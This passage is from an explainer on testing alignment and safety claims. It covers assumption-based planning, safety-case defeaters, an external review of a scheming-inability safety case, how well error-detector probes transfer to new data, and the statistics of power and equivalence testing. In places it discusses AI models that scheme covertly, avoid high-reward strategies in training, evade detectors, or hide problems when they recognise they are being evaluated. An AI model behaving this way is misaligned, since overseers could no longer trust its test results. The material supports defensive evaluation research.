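5. Compare studies that disagree, and list how they differ. If both results are sound, at least one of the differences must explain the disagreement. Plaut studied agents rather than chatbots, for instance, and his helpfulness training may have been weak. Such a list rarely settles the cause, and small studies can disagree by chance.

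### Assumption-based planning

Military planners have a similar problem, since they prepare for a world that doesn't exist yet. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method they developed for the US Army at RAND, a nonprofit research institute. It starts from an existing plan:

1. Identify the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
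2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could overturn within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be welcome.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In a 2002 book with the same title, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing".

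The RAND team found 23 assumptions behind a draft of the Army's future doctrine, 8 of them implicit. One explicit assumption was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations, but the plan wouldn't have changed much if that had turned out to be false. One implicit assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the plan would have been in serious trouble if they weren't. Of the examples Dewar and colleagues list, only the implicit assumptions were arguably important.

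An analyst can find implicit assumptions by looking for choices in the plan and asking what the world must be like for each choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" is a useful statement to examine because an army could sensibly do the opposite. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is less useful, since hardly any army would aim for bad ones. Similarly, a developer's decision to have a second model check the first reveals an assumption about how correlated their errors are, whereas a promise to build safe AI reveals very little.

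To find vulnerabilities, the team asked experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter, without anyone having to predict the future. An AI researcher could try the same exercise with today's safety tests and a model from several years in the future. The researcher might ask whether the model still writes out its reasoning in words people can read.

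Signposts are useful only if somebody knows what to watch for. Dewar and colleagues retell how the oil company Shell considered building an expensive platform for North Atlantic gas. The plan assumed that gas prices would not fall, and prices depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet oil and gas. Shell's planners worked out what kind of Soviet reform might end the limit and which politicians, including Mikhail Gorbachev, might lead that reform.

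The last three steps apply easily to the invented company whose reviewers check an AI's work. The reviewers catch at least 90 percent of errors if the work per review, Z, is at most 0.25. A sensible signpost would be Z = 0.2, where they still catch 91 percent. Hiring more reviewers would be a shaping action, and keeping the previous model ready for use would be a hedging action.

A signpost can also mislead. For evaluation awareness, the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested would have been a bad one.

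Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Their evidence is mainly that planners found it useful. That is a reason to try the method, but not to trust that its list of assumptions is complete.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

Engineers use assurance cases to argue that a system has some critical property. An assurance case breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence, and a safety case is an assurance case about safety. A defeater is a reason why some part of the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

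- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unreliable.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound.

Omitted variables are often undercutting defeaters, meaning they weaken the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. The hypothetical company measured its 95 percent detection rate correctly, but that rate didn't support a claim about heavier workloads.

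*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a future developer might make about an AI research agent trained through debate. It lists the argument's main assumptions: that the agent doesn't avoid high-reward strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, that debaters can't win with arguments whose flaws nobody can find, and that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough.

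One claim under the third assumption is that human judgment has only limited systematic error. Random mistakes should average out over training, but consistent ones would teach the agent to give wrong answers. The proposed evidence is a set of trial debates. Where answers are known, as in mathematics, researchers would compare people's verdicts with them. Elsewhere, they would check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. Buhl and colleagues record three defeaters:

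- It is hard to know how little systematic error is little enough.
- Good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers.
- People may have biases that the researchers don't know to look for.

The second defeater is an omitted variable of the kind step 2 of the search is meant to find. The variable is whether anyone can check the answer, and it never changes in the mathematical trials because the comparison needs a known answer. The third is a measurement problem that more trials scored in the same way wouldn't solve. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case and don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

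#### Who should look for defeaters?

A developer writing a safety case wants it to succeed, which makes its weaknesses harder to notice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) therefore recommends having other people attack it. The team first imagines that its case has failed and asks for the most likely reason. Colleagues who didn't work on the case then look for more reasons to doubt it, and then outsiders do the same. The developer revises the case after each round.

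*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a six-person outside review that Barrett later led. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. One premise was that such harm would require stealth on par with that of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else.

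The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two accidents. In 2012, a faulty software deployment caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Both accidents involved access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls, but no stealth.

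The reviewers define financial harm as severe above $1 billion, so the Knight Capital loss doesn't qualify. The CrowdStrike failure does, since it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. One such case refutes the premise that ordinary oversight always prevents severe harm, though we can't tell from an accident how easily an AI could cause such harm on purpose.

The reviewers also judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

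A defeater that a team reasonably dismisses today may become serious later. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording how severe each defeater would be, the assumptions behind that assessment, and why the team included or dismissed the defeater. Reviewers can then reopen the question when an assumption changes.

Small doubts also add up. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the doubts are independent, a developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component to be 95 percent confident in all seven (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95).

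### An example: does an error detector work on any text?

Suppose someone claims that a detector trained on a model's internal activations can spot errors in any text. Gorbett and colleagues built such a detector for shared errors, which ranks statements that two models both accept by how likely they are to be false. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They used two types of linear probe to read the models' verdicts. The detector's average AUROC fell from 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on to 0.64 on unseen datasets with one type, and from 0.73 to 0.66 with the other. Someone who had seen only the 0.82 and 0.73 could still have suspected a problem by following the five steps.

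The full claim is that the detector ranks errors well above correct statements for every text. The first results cover a much narrower range, since each detector was trained and tested on statements from one dataset.

Model version, the source of the text and training against the detector were also constant, so each is a candidate for the omitted variable. Each detector was trained and tested on the same two models. The statements came from existing datasets, not from the models under oversight, and nobody had trained the models to evade the detector.

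No proof supports the detector, but Gorbett and colleagues prove a result about a different check. They pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error, and this can be detected without knowing which statement is true. The proof assumes that exactly one statement in each pair is true, so the guarantee fails if the opposite is badly written. This assumption is a reason to examine negation, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that truth probes often fail on negated statements.

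A new dataset changes the topic, the wording, the type of judgment and the frequency of shared errors. The researchers also refitted the probes for each transfer test, so weaker probes may account for part of the drop. In real use, developers would also replace the models from time to time, which is another reason to include model version.

The results differ between datasets, which helps with the last step. The table shows how much of the detector's advantage over chance remained when the researchers trained it on the other datasets. For Geometry of Truth, AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.682, so the advantage shrank from 0.403 to 0.182, 45 percent of its original size.

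| Unseen dataset | Type of text | Advantage that survived |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | 89% |
| Geometry of Truth | Simple factual statements | 45% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 33% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | 14% |

The detector transferred best to film reviews, which have little in common with the other datasets, so an unfamiliar topic can't be the whole explanation. With the first type of probe, 67 of 428 combinations of model and dataset scored below chance, and the lowest AUROC was 0.11. Reviewers who relied on the detector in that lowest-scoring case would have checked mostly true statements first.

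The search leaves four main candidates:

| Candidate | Why it might matter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and type of text | The detector may learn signs of error specific to its training data | Large drops on most unseen datasets, but several things changed at once |
| Negation | The detector may respond to wording instead of truth | Earlier studies found failures in similar probes |
| Model version | Further training can shift a model's activations | Not tested for this detector |
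| Training against the detector | Training may reward errors that the detector misses | Not tested for this detector |

Bottman and Oblomkov's results are relevant to model version. After the model was trained further, their truth probe still ranked logic puzzles well but needed a new cutoff. They used a different probe on a single task, so their results don't settle the question here.

The study also suggests a hedge, which is to rank statements by how close the less certain probe is to its cutoff. This ranking gave an AUROC of 0.71 with one type of probe and 0.77 with the other, better than the transferred detector in both cases. It requires no examples of shared errors, although the probes still need labeled training data.

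### When does an objection deserve weight?

No procedure can guarantee finding every omitted variable. Dewar and colleagues say that planners can't know when they have found every important assumption, and recommend repeating the search and concentrating on the most important assumptions. Dewar's book gives the example of a romantic dinner, which a kitchen strike, a mudslide or a meteorite could ruin. A critic of an alignment claim can likewise always name one more variable. If that were enough to reject a claim, no evidence could support any claim, whether reassuring or alarming.

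An objection deserves weight if there is a mechanism by which the variable would affect the outcome, the variable is likely to change, and the change would be large enough to matter. The invented company's reviewers catch 95 percent of errors in tests and need to catch 90 percent, so "large enough" means more than five percentage points. Here are four possible objections:

| Objection | Mechanism | Likely to change? | Likely effect |
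|---|---|---|---|
| Every test took place on a Tuesday | None known | Yes | Unknown |
| Reviewers will get new screens | Text may be harder to read | Yes | Less than 1 point |
| Most reviewers may fall ill at once | Few people left to check | Very unlikely | Large |
| Work per review will rise to 0.5 | Less attention for each part | Yes | 10 points |

Only the last objection clearly meets all three conditions. The third objection might still deserve some attention if a missed error could be disastrous. Dewar and colleagues describe risk as roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing, so a large enough harm can make up for a low probability.

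These judgments can be wrong. Dewar and colleagues warn against shortening a list of vulnerable assumptions too eagerly, citing the disappearance of the military threat in Europe, which once seemed unlikely. The lack of a known mechanism is also a weak reason to dismiss a failure that someone has observed. Nobody has fully explained why the error detector transfers so badly to TruthfulQA, but a developer who plans to use it on similar questions should still take the result seriously.

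For the detector, the type of text meets all three conditions, because users will give a model many kinds of text and the measured drops are large. Training against the detector has a clear mechanism and could have a large effect, but the developer decides whether it happens. The objection is serious if the developer plans to use the detector's score as a training reward, and much weaker if the score is kept out of training.

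## How can a claim be tested once the variable is named?

Once researchers suspect that a variable matters, such as the work per review in the invented company, they can run a stress test, which deliberately changes that variable to see whether the claim fails. If little changes in the result, the claim looks safer, but the test may only have been too small to show a change.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size if the change is real. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of errors under a light workload and 85 percent under a heavy one, and the company plants 50 errors under each. An ordinary significance test would detect the difference only about 40 percent of the time. The company would need to plant about 140 errors under each workload to reach the conventional target of 80 percent power.

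Many safety tests are too small by this standard. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often several public sets of test prompts would detect a drop in a model's harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect it 23 percent of the time, and HarmBench, with 400, would detect it 19 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

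*Phantom Gains* (2026) is unusually careful with such a result. It tests whether training a model on its own outputs makes the model less safe. The smallest change its safety test could detect with 80 percent power was about 11 percentage points, and the change under discussion was about 10. The paper therefore doesn't claim that safety eroded or that it didn't. It does conclude that any change is smaller than about 11 points, but this doesn't quite follow, because a test with 80 percent power misses a change of that size one time in five.

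### The largest change that would not matter

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who says that nothing changed. Researchers fix in advance the largest change that wouldn't matter, called the margin, and assume that the real change is at least that large until the data rule it out. The margin can't be zero because, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the whole population. In research on back pain, one common margin is 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter pain scale, because patients begin to report feeling slightly better at that point.

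The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out a fall that large. Both tests pass at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

The company's margin is five percentage points, from 95 percent down to the required 90. Here are three possible results:

| Errors per workload | Caught, light load | Caught, heavy load | 90% interval for the fall, in points | Significant difference? | Fall of 5 points ruled out? |
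|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 94 | −4.3 to 6.3 | No | No |
| 400 | 380 | 376 | −1.7 to 3.7 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,400 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The company would report "no significant difference" with either 100 or 400 errors, but only the test with 400 supports the claim that workload doesn't matter. With 10,000 errors, the test would show that workload has a real effect, but one too small to worry about. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses equivalence tests because it has more than 11,000 paired trials, and in a sample that large even a trivial effect will be statistically significant.

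The margin should depend on how the claim will be used. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight high-scoring models were practically the same. It set a margin of 5 points because the gap between these models and the next group was 30 to 48 points, then repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7.

Instead of choosing a margin, some researchers report the smallest one their data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this to avoid leaving the choice to the researchers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does it too, but warns that such a figure shows only which effects the data exclude, not that the remaining ones are negligible. One of its own results excluded only effects above 0.427, which the paper calls inconclusive. Fixing the margin beforehand is better for an invariance claim, and Canale's preregistered measurements show that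 alignment researchers can commit to an analysis in advance.

Testing against a small margin requires a lot of data. According to *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, researchers can usually rule out effects as small as a tenth of a standard deviation only by pooling many studies.

### No failures in 300 trials

Safety tests often look for rare failures and find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence:

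p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, no failures in 300 trials puts the failure rate under about 1 percent, and none in 3,000 puts it under about 0.1 percent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion of the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

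Kaur shows that a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, quickly becomes weaker evidence as failures become rarer. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 percent, a clean run is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59 percent of the time.

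The rule requires independent trials, and test prompts are often variations on a few templates. If prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ) independent ones. Kohli applied the same correction to panels of AI judges. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are worth about 88, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent.

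Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a trial. An expert who tries 100 attacks, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five responses to each. Four prompts were flagged, a failure rate of 1.2 percent per prompt. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per response because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

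Even if every independent trial succeeds, the result applies only to the conditions tested. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) had AI models translate plain descriptions into a formal engineering language and correct their errors until none remained. This worked in all 604 cases. The paper concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5 percent, but only for similar cases and the same mixture of models. Similarly, 300 trials without a failure under a light workload do not limit how high the failure rate could be under a heavy one.

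### Changing the variable on purpose

The simplest stress test changes Z while X stays fixed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) kept the model and prompts the same and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The safety failure rate was about 5.5 percent at a temperature of zero and rose steadily as the temperature increased. Testing only at zero would have underestimated the failure rate at higher temperatures.

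Only a test that changes both X and Z can show whether Z alters the effect of X. The table compares the two formulas already considered for the company's detection rate.

| Capability (X) | Workload (Z) | 95 − 20·Z | 95 − 10·X·Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 85% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 75% |

The company can't distinguish the two formulas by changing only capability at a workload of 0. Changing only the workload for the model with X = 2 doesn't help either, because detection drops from 95 to 75 percent under both formulas. The company has to test all four combinations to learn whether capability matters under a heavy workload.

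Testing two values of Z may not be enough. If reviewers catch 85 percent of errors when they have too little to do, 95 percent with a moderate workload and 85 percent when overloaded, a test of only the two extremes shows no effect. Testing several levels also helps locate the point where the property fails, which matters more to the company than the average effect. Each level needs repeated runs because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from a Llama model matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5 percent of prompts, and that using three responses raised this to 95 percent.

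A good control matches everything except the variable of interest. If the company creates a heavy workload by giving reviewers longer documents, the documents may also be harder. It can avoid this by giving the same documents to a second, larger group, so that only the work per person differs. Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery was such a control, since it initially gave the same average reward as the checker, but not for valid work.

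A stress test also needs a positive control, a case where the evaluators know the failure is present. Otherwise, they can't tell a safe model from a test that never finds anything. Kaur suggests running the procedure on a reference model with a known dangerous capability and on an acceptable model, then comparing how often it finds a problem in each. If these rates are 90 and 10 percent, a run that finds nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with the reference model. If they are 90 and 85 percent, it is only 1.5 times as likely, even though the procedure is equally good at finding real problems. A model that can tell it is being evaluated might hide a problem that the reference model shows openly, and the calculation would then overstate the evidence that the model is acceptable.

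### Many variables at once

The number of trials grows quickly in a full factorial design, which tests every combination of values. Six variables with two values each have 2^6 = 64 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take 19,200 trials. The design is less wasteful than it sounds, because every trial provides information about all six variables, with half of the trials at each value of a given variable.

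A pairwise design covers every pair of values for every two variables, but not every larger combination. Six runs are enough to do this for six two-valued variables. In this example, 0 is a variable's condition in the company's original tests and 1 is a new condition. The six new conditions are a heavy workload, reports instead of computer programs, newly hired reviewers, hidden AI reasoning, a checklist for reviewers, and a tight deadline.

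| Run | Workload | Task | Reviewers | Reasoning | Checklist | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In any two columns, all four combinations of 0 and 1 appear at least once. With 300 trials per run, the design takes 1,800 trials, less than a tenth of the full number.

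The six runs cover 112 of the 160 combinations of three values. For example, no run gives experienced reviewers a heavy workload of reports. If only experienced reviewers skim reports when overloaded, the company won't find out. When a run fails, several pairs of values could be responsible, so the company has to follow up by changing fewer things at a time.

Effects can also cancel out. Suppose a heavy workload and a tight deadline each lower detection by 5 points, while reports and a checklist each raise it by 5. All six runs then give the same detection rate. But if the company later combines a heavy workload with a tight deadline and changes nothing else, detection falls by 10 points. Standard eight-run designs are worth the two extra runs because they cover every pair and can also separate the six individual effects, provided that the variables don't change one another's effects.

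### Variables that nobody can measure

Researchers can't always set the variable they suspect. For instance, someone comparing existing models may know nothing about how developers trained them. Researchers can still use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be to change the conclusion.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, give a simple answer for linear regression, which estimates the effect of a cause on an outcome while accounting for other measured variables. The hidden variable has to be related to both the cause and the outcome. Suppose it explains the same share, R, of the variation that remains in each. In the worst case, it accounts for the entire estimated effect when

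R/√(1 − R) = f, where f = |t|/√(degrees of freedom).

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated quantities. Solving for R gives the robustness value:

robustness value = ½·(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

If t = 4 and there are 100 degrees of freedom, f is 0.4 and the robustness value is about 33 percent. A hidden variable could then reduce the estimated effect to zero if it explained at least 33 percent of the remaining variation in both the cause and the outcome, but not if it explained less than 33 percent of both. With the same t and 10,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only about 4 percent, so a highly significant result from a large sample can still be fragile.

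Whether 33 percent is a lot depends on the subject. Cinelli and Hazlett use the example of a study in Darfur, which found that people injured in attacks on their villages held more pro-peace attitudes. The robustness value was 13.9 percent. A hidden variable as strong as gender would explain 12 percent of the remaining variation in attitudes but only 1 percent of the variation in who was injured. Gender was probably the main factor in whom attackers targeted within a village, so a hidden variable strong enough to explain the whole effect seems unlikely.

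A large difference between groups doesn't necessarily cause a large bias. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) studies how minimum wage increases affected teenage employment. The counties with and without increases differed a great deal in population, education and poverty, but accounting for these differences changed the estimate only from −2.8 to −3.7 percent. These characteristics explained 1.4 percent of the variation in employment trends among the counties without an increase, and their links to the trend and to the policy were only weakly aligned.

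How a variable is assigned also matters. Strezhnev (2026) reexamined a study in which everyone in a county had the same exposure to rising sea levels, in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*. A hidden variable could bias the result only through differences between counties, and correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 percent. A comparison of AI developers has a similar structure if each developer uses one training recipe for all its models.

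### What could be hiding an effect?

The robustness value shows what could explain away an observed effect. Researchers making an invariance claim have found little or no effect, so they need to know what could be hiding one.

Cinelli and Hazlett note that their tools can also assess whether a hidden variable is masking an effect. Suppose a study with 100 degrees of freedom estimates an effect of exactly zero, and the smallest effect that would matter is four standard errors. Then f is again 0.4, and a hidden variable would have to explain about 33 percent of the remaining variation in both the cause and the outcome to mask such an effect. If an effect of two standard errors would matter, 18 percent is enough.

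*Optimal Multilevel Matching in Clustered Observational Studies* (2014) combined this reverse question with an equivalence test. It compared similar students at public and subsidized private schools in Chile and found that their test scores differed by only 0.027 standard deviations. It then examined how much two apparently similar students could differ in their odds of attending a private school before the data no longer ruled out a real effect.

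| Effect to rule out, in standard deviations | Difference in odds that could hide it |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | A factor of 1.09 |
| 0.30 | A factor of 2.8 |
| 0.60 | A factor of 9.8 |

The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a small one. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) found a similar pattern for the effect of repeating a school year on juvenile crime. A 12 percent difference in the odds could mask the smaller of two possible effects, while masking the larger required a 46 percent difference. Neither "private schools make no difference" nor "fine-tuning makes no difference to honesty" specifies which effect sizes it excludes.

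### Carrying a result to a new population

A randomized experiment avoids hidden causes of this kind, but its result may not hold for other people or tasks. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, adapts the robustness value to this problem. Researchers usually give more weight to participants who resemble the new population. This works if they have measured every characteristic that changes the size of the effect and differs between the two populations. The robustness value measures how wrong the weights would have to be to overturn the result.

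Huang's example is an American job-training program with 16 sites. For women in Omaha, access to training raised earnings by about $1,100. After weighting, the predicted effect at the other 15 sites was $1,360, with a robustness value of 0.41. This means that to bring the prediction down to zero, errors in the weights would have to explain 41 percent of the variation in the ideal weights and 41 percent of the variation in how much individuals benefited. Compared with age, for example, an omitted characteristic would have to be about three times as strong. The prediction was close to the actual effect, which was $1,250.

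How much an effect varies between cases matters especially for invariance claims. Suppose a new training method raises a model's error rate by 10 points on legal questions and lowers it by 10 points on programming questions. A test with equal numbers of each shows no change in the average error rate. If 80 percent of the questions in deployment are legal and the rest are about programming, the average error rate there rises by 6 points.

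Weighting also requires that every type of case in the new population had some chance of being in the experiment. A company can reweight its tests if its users ask more legal questions than expected, but not to represent a model more capable than any it has tested.

### How many settings are enough?

Machine learning researchers have studied the related problem of training a model to rely on relationships that hold everywhere. A classifier that has seen cows only in pastures may learn to recognize grass instead of cows. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposes training on data from several settings and looking for features for which the same prediction rule works best in every setting. Grass should fail this test if some of the settings show cows on beaches.

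In one experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a model had to classify handwritten digits whose color was a misleading clue. Color matched the label 90 percent of the time in one training setting and 80 percent in the other, but only 10 percent of the time in the test. Shape matched the label 75 percent of the time in all three. Ordinary training led to about 17 percent accuracy in the test, and the paper's method led to about 67 percent.

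*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski, 2020) proves that, in a simple linear case, the method can fail when there are no more training settings than misleading features. The model can then combine those features into something that looks stable. The invented numbers below show how strongly two misleading features point toward the right answer.

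| Setting | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The sum is equally informative in both training settings, so training doesn't discourage the model from relying on it, but in deployment it indicates the wrong answer. A third training setting in which both features have a strength of 1 would expose the problem, because no combination of the two has the same strength in all three. Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that when the relationships aren't linear, the method can fail in settings that differ a lot from the training ones.

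The theorem is about training, but the same problem arises when testing claims. If a claim holds in two settings that differ in a dozen ways, some of those differences may have offset each other. Adding settings helps only if they differ in the variables that matter.

### Reporting a claim that survives

A claim that passes these tests still needs a stated range. Suppose the company tests three models, with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, and plants 400 errors for each model at each of three workloads. With every model, reviewers catch 380 errors at a workload of 0, 372 at 0.1 and 364 at 0.2. All three rates are above 90 percent. But if the true rate were only 90 percent, reviewers would still catch 364 or more errors about 28 percent of the time, while they would catch 372 or more only 3 percent of the time. The results therefore support the claim up to a workload of 0.1, and it would take about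 5,400 errors to have an 80 percent chance of extending it to 0.2.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Reviewers catch at least 90 percent of planted errors |
| Range | Capability from 0 to 2, work per review up to 0.1 |
| Evidence | 372 of 400 errors caught at a workload of 0.1 with each model |
| Variables tested | Capability and workload, in all nine combinations |
| Variables not tested | Type of task, reviewers' experience, errors subtler than the planted ones |
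| Reasons for a new test | A model above 2, a workload expected to pass 0.1, or a new type of task |

A developer has less incentive to write the list of untested variables than any other part, but the list shows readers where to look first if something goes wrong. The reasons for a new test work like the signposts in assumption-based planning, and they should leave time to run the test before conditions move outside the range.

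Kaur recommends that developers also report what counts as a trial, how strongly the trials depend on one another, and the smallest change the test was designed to detect. In nine public documents from AI developers, however, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

A new test should compare the latest model with the original one as well as with its predecessor. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that ruling out a large change in one step doesn't rule out small changes that add up over many steps. If each update lowers the company's detection rate by one point, every update can pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points, but after six updates the rate has fallen from 95 to 89 percent.
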